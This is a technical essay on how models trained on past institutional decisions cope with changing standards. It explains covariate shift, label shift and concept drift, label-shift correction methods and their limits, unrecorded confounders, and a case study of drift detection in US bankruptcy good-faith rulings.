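# Aligning AI to institutional standards that change over time

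## How a system learns a standard from past decisions

Courts, patent offices, licensing boards and content moderators decide large numbers of similar cases and keep a file on each. Engineers can train a machine-learning model on those files to predict how the institution would decide a new case. Researchers have built such models for many kinds of decisions, including human rights judgments and the moderation of newspaper comments. Such a model learns the institution's standard only from its past decisions. This becomes a problem when the standard changes, because the existing files still reflect the old one.

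A hypothetical board licenses electricians. Applicants fill in a form with their years of supervised work, their mark in a trade exam and the number of customer complaints against them. The board approves or refuses each application and stores the form with the outcome. A *decision record* is a stored past case, made up of the facts and the decision. The facts are the *features*, x, and the outcome is the *label*, y. The *standard* is the rule the board uses to decide the outcome from the facts, whether or not anyone has written it down.

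The records show only how often the board approved people with given facts, not the standard itself. Statisticians write this frequency as P(y|x), the probability of y given x. In training, the model computes a probability of approval for each stored application, and an algorithm adjusts the model to shrink the difference between that probability and the recorded outcome. After many rounds, the model's output comes close to the P(y|x) of the records. The output has to be a probability because cases with identical recorded facts can end differently in many fields, as *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) points out.

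The records of a whole period then split into two factors:

P(x,y) = P(x) P(y|x)

P(x) is the *case mix*, the make-up of the cases that reach the institution in that period. The approval rate is the average of P(y|x), the chance of approval for each kind of applicant, weighted by that kind's share of the applications. So the rate can change only if the case mix or P(y|x) changes.

### Four reasons why an approval rate moves

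Suppose the board approved 65% of applications last year and 50% this year. A training college may have closed, so more applicants have little supervised work. The board may have decided that short experience is no longer enough. Two lenient members may have retired and been replaced by stricter ones who apply the same written rules. Or the clerk may have started recording withdrawn applications as refusals, in which case the board is deciding applications as it did before.

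New applicants change P(x), the distribution of applications, and a new standard changes P(y|x), the probability of each decision given the application. New members also change P(y|x), even if no member changes their mind, because the board's P(y|x) is an average over its members, weighted by how many cases each one decides. If a lenient member approves 60% of applicants with short experience, a strict one approves 20%, and they split these cases equally, the board approves 40%. If the strict member decides nine in ten of them, the board approves 24%.

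Differences of this kind can be large and long-lived. Frakes and Wasserman (2016), in *Patent Office Cohorts*, studied nearly two million applications to the US patent office. They found that examiners hired in 1993 granted patents about 11 percentage points more often than those who started in the late 2000s, after controlling for experience, the year of the decision and other characteristics of the applications. No record shows how an examiner hired in 1993 would have treated a particular application that went to a newer colleague. As *The Patent Lottery* (2026) notes, studies of examiners observe one decision per application and have to infer from averages how other examiners would have decided.

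In practice, several causes can change decisions at the same time. According to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026), an analysis by a nonpartisan American data project, immigration judges denied 94% of asylum cases in June 2026. Many of the judges were new. Only 43% of the 743 judges who decided asylum cases in fiscal 2026 had served before President Trump took office. The Executive Office for Immigration Review, which runs these courts, kept hiring during the year and put its total hires for the year at over 300 permanent judges (EOIR, 2026). But turnover cannot be the whole explanation, because TRAC also followed the 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout fiscal 2021 to 2026, and three-quarters of them denied a larger proportion in 2026 than in 2021. The increase averaged 33 percentage points. Even that comparison does not isolate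 a changed standard, since the same judges may have faced different cases. TRAC lists the types of case on a judge's docket, detention and current immigration policy among the factors that shape a denial rate.

Unrecorded facts cause a similar difficulty. Suppose the board also telephones former employers, and nobody writes down what they say. If employers' opinions of applicants get worse, the board approves a smaller share of applicants whose forms look the same as before, so P(y|x) drops even though the board applies the same rule. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) calls one version of this confounder drift, in which there is a change in the distribution of an outside factor that influences both a recorded feature and the outcome. In the paper's medical example, severely ill patients are more likely to get a treatment and less likely to recover,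 so a change in how ill the patients are can alter the observed link between treatment and recovery even though the treatment works as well as ever. If nobody recorded severity, observational data alone cannot show whether the patients' severity or the treatment's effectiveness changed.

This is probably common in institutional files. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) describes changes in P(y|x) as prevalent in tabular data (rows and columns, like the clerk's) and attributes them to missing variables and hidden confounders. P(y|x) therefore represents the standard only to the extent that x includes the information the board used.

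### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

Machine learning has names for the main patterns. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the clerk records a single fact, whether the applicant has at least four years of supervised work. In the first year half of the applicants do. The approval rate can then fall from 65% to 50% in several ways:

| | Share of applicants with four years | Approved, with four years | Approved, with less | Approved overall |
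|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 50% | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Covariate shift | 20% | 90% | 40% | 50% |
| Concept drift | 50% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Label shift | 42% | 83% | 26% | 50% |

*Covariate shift* means that the case mix changes while the standard stays the same. In the notation of *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), p(x)p(y|x) becomes q(x)p(y|x), where p refers to the earlier period and q to the later one. A model from the first year still gives the right probabilities, 90% and 40%. It may have seen few examples of a kind of applicant who is now common, so its errors on them start to matter more, even though the board's rule has not changed.

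*Concept drift* here means a change in how decisions (y) depend on cases (x), so that p(x)p(y|x) becomes p(x)q(y|x). The old model still gives applicants with short experience a 40% chance of approval when the board now approves 10% of them. The mix of cases, p(x), often changes at the same time.

*Label shift* means that the share of each outcome changes while the cases within each outcome look the same as before, so p(x|y)p(y) becomes p(x|y)q(y). This suits problems in which the outcome produces the facts. In an epidemic, more patients have the disease, but a sick patient shows the same symptoms as last year. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) separates such problems from those in which the label follows from the features, as it does in a licensing decision. In the label-shift row, the chance of approval falls in both groups, from 90% to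 83% and from 40% to 26%, simply because the overall share of approvals has fallen. A change in P(y|x) can therefore also occur under label shift. The usual correction for label shift assumes that P(x|y) has not changed.

Definitions of these terms vary. Webb and colleagues, *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) and many others use "concept drift" for any change in P(x,y), including covariate shift. Other papers, such as *Hoeffding adaptive splitting trees for data stream classification with concept drift* (2026), call a change in P(x) alone "virtual" drift and a change in P(y|x) alone "real" drift. From here on, concept drift means a change in P(y|x).

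### What a changed standard can look like

Suppose the board gives ten points for each year of supervised work, adds the examination mark, subtracts twenty points for each complaint, and approves applicants who reach 100. Ana has four years, a mark of 70 and no complaints, which makes 110. Ben has five years, a mark of 75 and one complaint, which makes 105. Carl has three years, a mark of 72 and no complaints, which makes 102. All three get a licence.

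If the board raises the threshold to 108, applicants like Ben and Carl fail. If it instead raises the weight of a complaint from twenty points to thirty, Ben drops to 95 and fails, but Carl still passes. Ben's refusal fits either change, so the clerk needs cases like Carl's to tell which one the board made. The board might also add a new requirement, such as proof of liability insurance, and then Ana can fail because of something the old form didn't cover. Retraining on the old columns won't help with the new requirement, however many recent cases the clerk adds, because those columns don't record insurance.

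Real institutions move thresholds, change the weights they give to factors, and add new grounds for decisions. *No Time Like the Present* (Justen, Müller and Niemann, 2022), a study of comment moderation at a German newspaper, gives a manager's decision to raise the threshold for restricting comments as an example of real drift. Under Barboza and colleagues' definitions, a moved threshold or a changed weight is "target drift", in which the same causes produce the outcome in a new way. A new ground is "structural drift", in which the list of causes itself changes. *LawShift* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) makes finer distinctions for legislation, sorting revisions of statutes into 31 types, and reports that leading models for predicting judgments were neither designed nor evaluated for any such revision.

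A change may also affect only some cases, which Webb and colleagues call subconcept drift. A heavier penalty for complaints makes no difference to anyone without a complaint, so if complaints are rare, the overall approval rate will hardly change. Webb and colleagues give the example of a new form of fraud, which changes the probabilities for the transactions it involves but not for older kinds of fraud.

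Standards can also change at different speeds. A new statute with a fixed starting date produces a *sudden* change. A board that replaces its members one at a time would probably produce a *gradual* one. Webb and colleagues describe one version of gradual change as a mixture, (1 − f) × old + f × new, where f rises from 0 to 1 as the new way of deciding takes over. The asylum grant rate in the United States fell over years. According to TRAC, it was above 50% earlier in President Biden's term, 32% at its end and 5.5% in June 2026.

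A change can also be reversed, as when a board tightens its rules after a fatal accident and relaxes them a year later. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) calls the return of an earlier pattern "recurrent drift". The old records then become useful again, which is a problem if they have been deleted. Webb and colleagues add that a system that adapts to a very brief change may lose accuracy if it cannot restore the old model afterwards.

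### Why the choice of test records matters

Developers commonly test a model by training it on a random part of the records and comparing its predictions with outcomes in the rest. For the electricians' board, this hides the change. The pooled records cover the first year and the year of concept drift, with 1,000 applications each. Of the 1,000 applicants with short experience, the board approved 200 in the first year and 50 in the second, or 25% over the two years. A model trained on a random 80% of these records predicts about 25% for this group, and in the remaining 20% of records, about 25% of the group got a licence. The model looks well calibrated, but the board did not apply that standard in either year and will approve about 10% next year. Training on the first year and testing on the second reveals the change, because the model predicts 40% and the board approved 10%.

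The result also depends on the measure. A developer who turns each prediction into a yes or no and counts how many match the board's decisions would see an improvement, from 75% in the first year to 90% in the second. The prediction is yes for everyone with four years and no for everyone else. Agreement rises because the stricter board refuses more of the people for whom the prediction was already no.

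Justen and colleagues studied 256,173 reader comments that professional moderators had accepted or rejected between November 2018 and June 2020. They trained two classifiers on equal numbers of comments and tested both on the same comments from the last eight months. One classifier was trained only on earlier comments, the other on a random sample from the whole period. They were compared on F1 score, which combines the share of rejected comments a classifier finds with the share of its flags that are correct (1 is perfect). The classifier trained on the random sample scored 0.632, and the one trained on earlier comments scored 0.590. The gap widened from about 0.04 in November 2019 to 0.10 in June 2020.

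The paper attributes this drop mainly to new vocabulary. The word "corona" was new to the test period and appeared 3,019 times in March and April 2020 alone. That is a change in the mix of cases and should not be read as moderators changing their minds. *EUROPA* (2024) found an even larger gap, 14.1 points of F1, in generating keyphrases for legal documents, a task that involves no verdict. A drop on later records shows that something changed, but identifying the cause requires separate evidence.

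Sometimes a model trained only on past cases predicts about as well as one trained on cases from before and after the test year. In *Taking the Law More Seriously by Investigating Design Choices*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2023) predicted whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation of Article 6, the right to a fair trial. For each test year, they trained models either on all earlier cases or on the same number of random cases from before and after that year. They scored the predictions with a correlation measure where 0 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect. Over 1979–2022, the language model BERT scored 21.8 with random cases and 8.2 with past ones; over 2000–2022, it scored 26.7 and 26.3. A simpler method, naive Bayes, did better with past cases in both periods. Results for the early years fluctuated a lot, possibly because there were so few cases to train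 on, so BERT's large gap over the full period is weak evidence that the standard changed. It also made little difference whether the training cases went back 5 years, 35 years or somewhere in between. Steging and colleagues take this as a sign that the interpretation of Article 6 stayed fairly stable.

Papers differ on how legal benchmarks usually split cases into training and test sets. Ovcharov (2026), in *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction*, describes random splitting as the usual practice, whereas *EUROPA* says that chronological splitting is. *ChronosLex* (2024) reports a move from random to chronological splits as researchers noticed that random ones gave over-optimistic results. *How Much is a Human Right Worth?* (2026), a benchmark for predicting damages in human rights cases, trains on the earliest 70% of judgments, uses the next 10% to choose between models and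 tests on the latest 20%. It also selects 1,000 of the 2,897 test judgments that resemble the earlier ones in make-up, which removes part of the difference in case mix, at least as far as the recorded features capture it.

### Three questions for every case

Anyone who runs a model like the electricians' board's has to settle three questions, which also come up in bankruptcy courts, patent offices and school examinations.

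The approval rate alone is not enough to detect the change. A drift detector, a procedure that monitors incoming cases for signs of change, can raise an alarm, but the alarm does not show which of the four causes triggered it.

Whether the system can be adjusted to a new standard depends on how many decisions have been made under that standard, whether the old records are still useful, and whether the files contain the facts that now matter.

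Whether a model should adjust when a board becomes stricter depends on why the board changed. The board may have had good reasons, or it may have become stricter without anyone deciding that it should. A model that follows the latest decisions will copy the board in both cases.

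## Label-shift correction, and why it misses a changed standard

If the electricians' board takes four months to decide, the clerk always has four months of applications without decisions, and a model that may be out of date. Several statistical methods can adjust the model using only those applications. They assume label shift, which means that approved applicants look the same as approved applicants did before, and refused applicants the same as refused ones did. When a board changes its standard, this assumption is usually false, and the methods can leave the model uncorrected or make it worse.

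### Black box shift estimation

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) introduced the best known of these methods, black box shift estimation. In the paper's example, a hospital trains a model on X-rays from a year in which 0.1% of patients had pneumonia, and in January the model flags 5% of patients. The true share is probably not 5%, because the model makes mistakes. But the hospital knows from old cases how often the model makes each kind of mistake, so it can use those error rates to estimate the true share. The method uses only the model's predictions, so it works with any model, even a biased or inaccurate one.

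In a simpler version of the electricians' board example, with new numbers, the clerk records only whether the applicant's exam score was high or low. In the first period the board approved 500 of 1,000 applicants. Of those approved, 80% had a high score, compared with 20% of those refused. The model predicts approval for every high score and refusal for every low one.

The clerk first builds a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often each prediction occurred with each decision. This requires old cases that the model was not trained on, so Lipton and colleagues split the old records in half and train on only one half.

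| | Board approved | Board refused |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted approval | 40% | 10% |
| Model predicted refusal | 10% | 40% |

Next, the clerk runs the model on the new forms and counts the predictions. Suppose it predicts approval for 62% of them.

The third step is to solve for the new share of approvals, q. If approved applicants look as they did before, the model still predicts approval for 80% of them, and likewise for 20% of the refused. So

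0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.62

and q = 0.70. An institution with more than two outcomes has one such equation for each outcome. In matrix form they read Cw = μ, where C is the confusion matrix, μ lists the share of new cases with each prediction, and w lists each outcome's new share divided by its old share. Multiplying μ by the inverse of C gives w. For the board, w is 1.4 for approvals (0.70/0.50) and 0.6 for refusals (0.30/0.50).

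Finally, the clerk retrains the model on the old records, counting each approved case 1.4 times and each refused case 0.6 times. The 400 high scorers whom the board approved now count as 560, and the 100 whom it refused count as 60. A high scorer's chance of approval therefore rises from 80% to 90%, and a low scorer's rises from 20% to 37%. These probabilities are correct if label shift happened. Epidemiologists used the same kind of estimate for screening tests as early as 1966.

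### The likelihood method

Saerens and colleagues published an alternative in 2002 that uses the model's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no predictions. It searches for the share of approvals that makes the new forms most likely. In the first round, the clerk averages the old probabilities, 80% for each high score and 20% for each low one. With 62% high scores, the average is 57.2%. In the second round, the clerk uses Bayes' rule to adjust each applicant's probability for an approval rate of 57.2% instead of 50%, then averages again and gets 61.7%. The third round gives 64.6%, and the rounds converge on 70%, the same answer as before.

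Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, showed that this method can be trusted when the model is calibrated, meaning that the board approved about 80% of the old applicants to whom the model gives an 80% chance of approval. Neural networks are often uncalibrated without a further adjustment, and the likelihood method then does worse than black box shift estimation. With a calibrated model it does better, and its mean squared error was between a half and a tenth as large in experiments on synthetic data and images. Garg and colleagues attribute the advantage to information that the confusion matrix discards, since it counts probabilities of 51% and 99% alike as predictions of approval. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that later papers rarely mention the need for accurate probabilities, although the original paper did.

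### When the forms determine an answer

Both methods also need every outcome in the new period to have occurred in the old one. If the board starts issuing provisional licences, the old records contain no examples of provisional licensees.

The predictions must also differ between outcomes. A model that predicts approval for half of the approved and half of the refused gives the equation 0.5q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5, which any q satisfies. If a slightly better model predicts approval for 55% of the approved and 45% of the refused, solving for q means dividing by 0.10, so an error of one percentage point in the share of predicted approvals becomes an error of ten points in the estimate. In one experiment in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023), the divisor was below 0.05 in 46 of the 100 worst errors made with the two-outcome formula.

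The clerk can check both conditions on the old records, but the label-shift assumption concerns the new decisions, which the clerk doesn't have yet.

### A stricter board and better applicants

Suppose the applicants are the same but the board is stricter. It now approves 60% of the 500 high scorers and 10% of the 500 low scorers, for a total of 350 approvals, or 35%. The model still predicts approval for 500 applicants, so the equation gives q = 0.50. The likelihood method also stays at 50%, because the old probabilities already average 50%. The forms are the same as last year's, so no calculation that uses only the forms can detect that the board has changed.

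Suppose instead that the board keeps its old standard and the applicants improve, so that 62% have high scores. The board approves 80% of the high scorers and 20% of the low ones, or 57.2% overall. Both methods estimate 70%, because the forms look exactly as they did under label shift.

| | High scores | True approval rate | Label-shift estimate | Average of the old probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
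| Label shift | 62% | 70% | 70% | 57.2% |
| Stricter board | 50% | 35% | 50% | 50% |
| Better applicants | 62% | 57.2% | 70% | 57.2% |

More forms would not help. *Graph–Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (Kimura, 2025) and *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) add measures of uncertainty to the estimated shares, which is useful when the old records are few. But this uncertainty comes from the limited number of cases. A simple 95% interval for the stricter board runs from about 45% to 55% with 1,000 new forms and from about 48% to 52% with 10,000, and neither interval includes 35%.

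Lipton and colleagues offer two safeguards. The first tests whether any shift has happened by comparing the model's predictions in the two periods. They point out that it can sometimes detect concept drift too, but only if the applicants have also changed, so it can't detect the stricter board. The second checks the label-shift assumption by reweighting the old cases and comparing their features with those of the new forms. The check passes for the stricter board because the weights are all 1 and the features match perfectly. It also passes for the better applicants, because the form has only two possible values and the weights can reproduce the 62%. If the clerk recorded several score bands, the check could catch the better applicants, but it would still miss the stricter board.

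Lipton and colleagues recommend their method as one of the first things to try, even when the label-shift assumption fails. That seems risky for decision records. In the case with better applicants, the old model was right about everyone, and the correction would move its average almost 13 points away from the truth.

### What a known approval rate adds

An institution may publish its overall approval rate long before anyone can match decisions to individual forms. Suppose the clerk learns that the stricter board approved 35%. The weights are then 0.7 for approvals (0.35/0.50) and 1.3 for refusals (0.65/0.50), and the corrected chances of approval are 68% for high scorers and 12% for low scorers. The true figures are 60% and 10%, so the corrected estimates are closer than the old model's 80% and 20%, even though the correction rests on a false assumption.

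The clerk can discover that the assumption is false. Half of the applicants have high scores, so approval chances of 68% for high scorers and 12% for low scorers imply an overall approval rate of 40%, but the board approved 35%. Similarly, if approved and refused applicants each had high scores as often as they used to, a 35% approval rate would mean that 41% of all applicants had high scores, but 50% do.

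This mismatch does not show that the standard changed, since better applicants also produce one (57.2% approved, against an estimate of 70%). The clerk can learn more by comparing the known approval rate with the average of the old probabilities, in the last column of the table, which is the rate the old standard would produce with the new applicants. That average equals the true rate for the better applicants and is 15 points too high for the stricter board. A match could still be a coincidence, because a board that moved to approving 90% of high scorers and 10% of low ones would also approve 50% overall.

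### Why the assumption fits diseases better than decisions

*Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017) notes that label shift suits outcomes that cause the recorded facts. Pneumonia causes the shadow on an X-ray, but the board's decision does not cause the electricians' exam scores, which exist before it. If the board refuses 100 high scorers it would previously have approved, high scorers make up 31% of the refused instead of 20%, and 86% of the approved instead of 80%. The applicants are the same, so both changes come from the board's new standard.

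González and colleagues tested this kind of change on Amazon reviews of books and electronics. They counted a review as positive if its star rating was above a cut-off, and used different cut-offs for the training and test reviews. The same review could be positive under one cut-off and negative under the other, just as an applicant can pass before a board raises its threshold and fail afterwards. The researchers made all five ratings equally common in both sets, so the mix of reviews stayed the same. All six methods they tried, including the two-outcome version of black box shift estimation and the likelihood method, overestimated the share of positive reviews when the test cut-off was higher than the training cut-off and underestimated it when the test cut-off was lower.

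The same methods can work well when their assumption holds. When González and colleagues changed only the share of positive reviews, by 50 points, the likelihood method was off by less than 3 points on average, while counting the model's predictions was off by about 17. When they instead trained on electronics reviews and tested on book reviews, with half the reviews positive in both, the likelihood method was off by 20 points and averaging the model's probabilities was off by 6.5. When both the product and the share of positives changed, the likelihood method was usually the better of these two again.

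They also found that a bad method can look accurate by accident. Averaging probabilities underestimated the share of positives by about 15 points when that share rose from 50% to 75%. Raising the cut-off in the test reviews pushed the estimate up relative to the truth, so the two errors partly cancelled. An institution that checks only whether an estimated rate was right in one year could therefore misjudge the method.

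### Label shift in a stream of cases

Applications arrive continuously, and the share of approvals may keep changing. In *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2022) study a model that receives a small batch of cases without outcomes in each round. Their algorithm uses black box shift estimation to estimate the current share of each outcome, reweights the model's errors on the old labelled cases to match, and updates the model. They measure performance by *dynamic regret*, which is the algorithm's total expected loss minus that of a competitor that uses the best model for each round. Earlier work by Wu and colleagues used the best single model for the whole period as the competitor, which is a weak comparison when conditions keep changing. Bai and colleagues prove an upper bound on dynamic regret that is proportional to V^(1/3) T^(2/3), where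 T is the number of rounds and V is the total change in the outcome shares.

The proof assumes that P(x|y) never changes, so the guarantee does not apply if the board becomes a little stricter every month while the applicants stay the same. In that case, the estimated approval rate stays around 50%.

Later papers make the updates faster or reduce the computation they need, but keep the assumption. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) handles streams of cases and uneven training data. *Label Shift Aware Adaptation for Online Zero-shot Learning with Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training* (2026) corrects the outputs of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, as new images come in, without retraining. The assumption is often reasonable in image recognition, because a photograph of a bus looks much the same however many buses there are.

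Institutions have some labels of this kind too. Suppose a few applicants to the board submit forged certificates, and a model detects them by their fonts and mismatched dates. Forgery produces those features. As long as forgers keep working the same way, the clerk can use black box shift estimation to learn that forgeries have risen from 1% to 3% of applications before investigators check the new applications.

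It isn't always obvious whether a label records a condition or a judgment. In Lipton and colleagues' pneumonia example, the labels record whether a physician diagnosed the disease. If physicians began to diagnose milder cases, the standard for the label would change even though the disease had not. Having physicians judge a fixed set of old X-rays again, as anchor cases, could reveal that change, but new X-rays without diagnoses could not.

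### Splitting a change in the approval rate

Once the board has decided some of the new applications, the clerk can do without the label-shift assumption. With p for the earlier period and q for the later one, the change in the approval rate splits into two sums over the kinds of applicant:

change = Σ [q(x) − p(x)] p(y|x) + Σ q(x) [q(y|x) − p(y|x)]

The first sum, the *case-mix part*, is the change that would have happened if the board had applied its old standard to the new applicants. The second, the *standard part*, is the difference between what the new applicants got and what the old standard would have given them.

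Suppose the applicants improve to 62% high scores and the board also becomes stricter, approving 60% of high scorers and 10% of low scorers. The approval rate falls 9 points, from 50% to 41%. Under the old standard, it would have been 57.2%. The change in case mix therefore added 7.2 points, and the change in the standard subtracted 16.2. The drop in the overall rate is little more than half the drop caused by the stricter standard.

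The split depends somewhat on which change the clerk applies first. If the clerk first applies the new standard to the old applicants, the rate falls from 50% to 35%, so the standard part is −15 points, and the better applicants then add 6. The two versions differ by 1.2 points because a high score adds 50 points to the chance of approval under the new standard, compared with 60 under the old one. Either order is valid, but the clerk should use the same one when comparing several years.

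The clerk also needs enough decisions. The 60% has a margin of error of about 4 points with 500 high scorers in the later period, and about 14 points with 50. The first decisions may also be unrepresentative. If the board decides easy cases first, the approval rate among the first 50 high scorers could be well above the rate among the rest.

A real form has many columns, so most combinations of facts occur only once, and the clerk has to replace the table of approval chances with models. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe a way to find where the two standards differ. They first train a classifier to tell which data set a case came from, and use its output to weight the cases so that both sets have the same mix of applicants. Then they fit one prediction model to each set, and use a small decision tree to describe the kinds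 of cases where the two models' predictions differ most. For the board, the tree might pick out applicants with one complaint and less than five years of work, and the clerk could then check whether a new rule applies to them.

This only works for kinds of cases that occur in both periods. If the board receives its first applications from foreign-trained electricians, no old decisions show how it would have treated them before. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) similarly splits a model's loss of accuracy into three parts: the loss from moving from the old mix of cases to a mix that the two periods share, the loss from a change in P(y|x) within that shared mix, and the loss from moving from the shared mix to the new one.

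### Facts that nobody wrote down

The decomposition treats every change in P(y|x) as a change in the standard. This attribution can be completely wrong if officers use facts that are missing from the record.

In the earlier example, the board's approvals fell from 50% to 35%, with 500 high scorers and 500 low scorers in each period. Suppose its members also rely on telephone references that nobody records, and apply the same rule in both periods. Only the references change, with the share of applicants who have a good one falling from 80% to 40%.

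| | Chance of approval, both periods | Applicants, first period | Approved | Applicants, second period | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score, good reference | 90% | 400 | 360 | 200 | 180 |
| High score, bad reference | 40% | 100 | 40 | 300 | 120 |
| Low score, good reference | 25% | 400 | 100 | 200 | 50 |
| Low score, bad reference | 0% | 100 | 0 | 300 | 0 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 350 |

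The clerk's file contains only scores and decisions. It shows approvals falling from 80% to 60% among high scorers and from 20% to 10% among low scorers, exactly as it did when the board became stricter. The decomposition therefore attributes all 15 points to the standard. If the file also included references, the decomposition would attribute all 15 to the case mix. The file can also hide a stricter standard, because approval rates may not change at all if references improve at the same time.

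More data with the same columns cannot show whether the standard changed. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) makes the general point that covariate shift can stop holding when features are removed. P(y|x) may be the same in both periods given all the facts, but differ given only some of them. Label-shift methods don't solve this problem because, as Lipton and colleagues acknowledge, neither label shift nor covariate shift holds when an unobserved variable affects both the features and the outcome.

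Liu and colleagues provide some evidence on how common changes in P(y|x) are in real tabular data. They trained models on one population and tested them on another, mostly using US census records and traffic data from different states and cities. Accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points in 169 pairs of populations. Changes in P(y|x) accounted for more than half of the fall in 87.2% of those pairs. They accounted for 89% of the fall when a model that predicted incomes in California was used in Puerto Rico.

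These figures are probably weaker evidence about institutions than they seem. The 169 pairs are all cases where a model did badly, so they don't represent shifts in general. The outcomes are mostly facts about people, such as whether someone earns more than $50,000, rather than official decisions. Nearly all the comparisons are between places. The one comparison over time that Liu and colleagues highlight used census data on public health insurance from 2010 and 2017. Accuracy fell by 6.4 points, and changes in P(y|x) accounted for only 13% of that drop. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* covers 7,650 pairs, but these also compare places.

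Liu and colleagues suspect that missing columns cause most of these changes, and one of their tests supports this. The income model was 81.7% accurate in California and 71.4% accurate in Puerto Rico. When they added a column for how well each person speaks English, accuracy in Puerto Rico rose to 79.7% and the gap shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. Most of the apparent difference in how people's circumstances relate to their income disappeared with that addition.

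Liu and colleagues could add a column for English for both places because the census had already asked about it. The board's clerk can start recording references now, but can recover those from the first period only if the members remember their telephone calls.

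## Good faith in American bankruptcy law: detecting a change from the cases

Americans who cannot pay their debts can file for different kinds of bankruptcy. Under Chapter 7 of the Bankruptcy Code, they give up their property, apart from exempt items, to pay their creditors. Under Chapter 13, they keep their property and repay some of their debts out of income, following a plan that a bankruptcy judge must approve. When Congress rewrote Chapter 13 in 1978, it set six conditions for approval. One is that the debtor has proposed the plan "in good faith", a phrase Congress did not define.

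Judges soon disagreed about plans that paid little or nothing to unsecured creditors, who hold no collateral. *In Re Ronald Estus and Doris Estus* (1982), a federal appeals ruling from the Eighth Circuit usually called *Estus*, describes three approaches. Some judges rejected such plans because they thought good faith required a meaningful payment. Others approved them as long as creditors got at least what Chapter 7 would have given them, which was often nothing. A third group looked at the circumstances of each case.

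Ronald and Doris Estus owed about $11,000 to thirty unsecured creditors, including $2,942 on a government education loan. They had $253 a month left after expenses. They proposed to pay $250 a month for fifteen months, which would pay off two small secured debts and their mortgage arrears but leave nothing for the unsecured creditors. An Arkansas bankruptcy judge approved the plan because those creditors would have received nothing under Chapter 7 either, and the district court agreed.

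The Eighth Circuit reversed and told judges to ask whether a plan abuses the "provisions, purpose or spirit of Chapter 13". They were to weigh the percentage repaid along with eleven other factors, such as the length of the plan, the debtor's likely future income, the type of debt and the debtor's sincerity. The Estuses' plan looked doubtful because it ran for fifteen months instead of the more common three years, did not account for likely pay rises, and would have cancelled a student loan that could not be cancelled under Chapter 7. The lower courts had not examined these points, so the Eighth Circuit sent the case back to them.

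Four other appeals courts had ruled on good faith earlier in 1982, and none of them required a fixed level of repayment. In *Goeb v. Heid*, the Ninth Circuit said it would rather wait for Congress to add conditions than create a rigid one itself.

A model trained on earlier decisions like those in Arkansas would learn that a plan paying unsecured creditors nothing was acceptable if Chapter 7 would also have paid them nothing. After *Estus*, a judge could refuse the same plan. This change in P(y|x) has a documented date and a written explanation, so it is a good test of whether a program can detect a changed standard from the decisions alone.

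### A new decision tree after every case

Edwina Rissland and Timur Friedman ran such a test in *Detecting Change in Legal Concepts* (1995). They took 55 good-faith cases from 1980 to 1990, described each by 61 features, and gave them to a program in date order. After each case the program rebuilt a *decision tree*, a model that predicts an outcome from the answers to a series of questions about the facts. The question at the root of the tree applies to every case, and the answer to each question determines which one comes next.

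The program compared each new tree with the one before and calculated an instability score, in which changes near the root counted for more. In a simplified version, replacing the root question, which comes first, might score 1, replacing a question one level down 1/2, and replacing one two levels down 1/4. The score is high if the root question changes from how much the plan repays to what type of debt is involved, and low if the only change is a new question about medical expenses at the end of one branch.

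A single unusual case can also change a tree, so the program tested the scores for a trend over 12 cases. Rissland and Friedman write in their summary that the program raised the alarm by case 18, and in the fastest setting it did so at case 13.

That is quick, but trees built from so few cases are unstable even when the standard hasn't changed. Suppose each of the 61 features were set by a coin toss, and judges approved about half of the plans. After 13 cases, there would still be about a 75% chance that at least one feature matched the outcome, or its opposite, in 11 or more of them. A tree could easily put that feature at its root and drop it a few cases later, so an early alarm needs confirmation.

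After the alarm, the program built a replacement tree and compared its predictions with those of the old tree. The replacement predicted less accurately, so the program rejected the change, even though the change had occurred.

### Refining a concept and replacing it

Rissland and Friedman explain that the new rulings refined the old concept of good faith without contradicting it. The old cases were therefore still useful for predicting new ones.

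A made-up example shows how this can make a test of predictions fail. Suppose that 80 of the next 100 plans would have the same outcome under the old and new standards, and 20 would not. A tree trained on many old cases gets 72 of the 80 right and 4 of the 20, or 76 in total. A tree trained on a few recent cases gets 56 of the 80 right and 16 of the 20, or 72 in total. The tree trained on old cases scores higher, even though the new standard changes the outcome for 20 of the plans.

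Scoring the two groups separately would reveal the change. Using each tree for the group it predicts better would get 88 plans right. This requires knowing which plans the change affects. *Estus* helps because it says which kinds of plan deserve a closer look.

If a court had reversed the old standard and decided every plan the opposite way, even a poor replacement tree would have beaten the old one. The program's test is much better suited to detecting that kind of change than to detecting when courts add considerations to an existing rule.

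More recent experiments also suggest that old records often remain useful. In *Real vs. Virtual Drift*, Hinder, Brinkrolf and colleagues (2026) trained models on 400 cases from one period, then added 200 cases from a distribution that had drifted. On most synthetic data streams with a change in P(y|x), the extra cases were very likely to worsen predictions. On three real-world streams with their natural drift, they were more likely to improve predictions. The researchers explain that the best model differed only slightly between periods, so the benefit of more training data outweighed the harm from outdated cases. These streams concern electricity, forest cover and weather, so they are only indirect evidence about courts.

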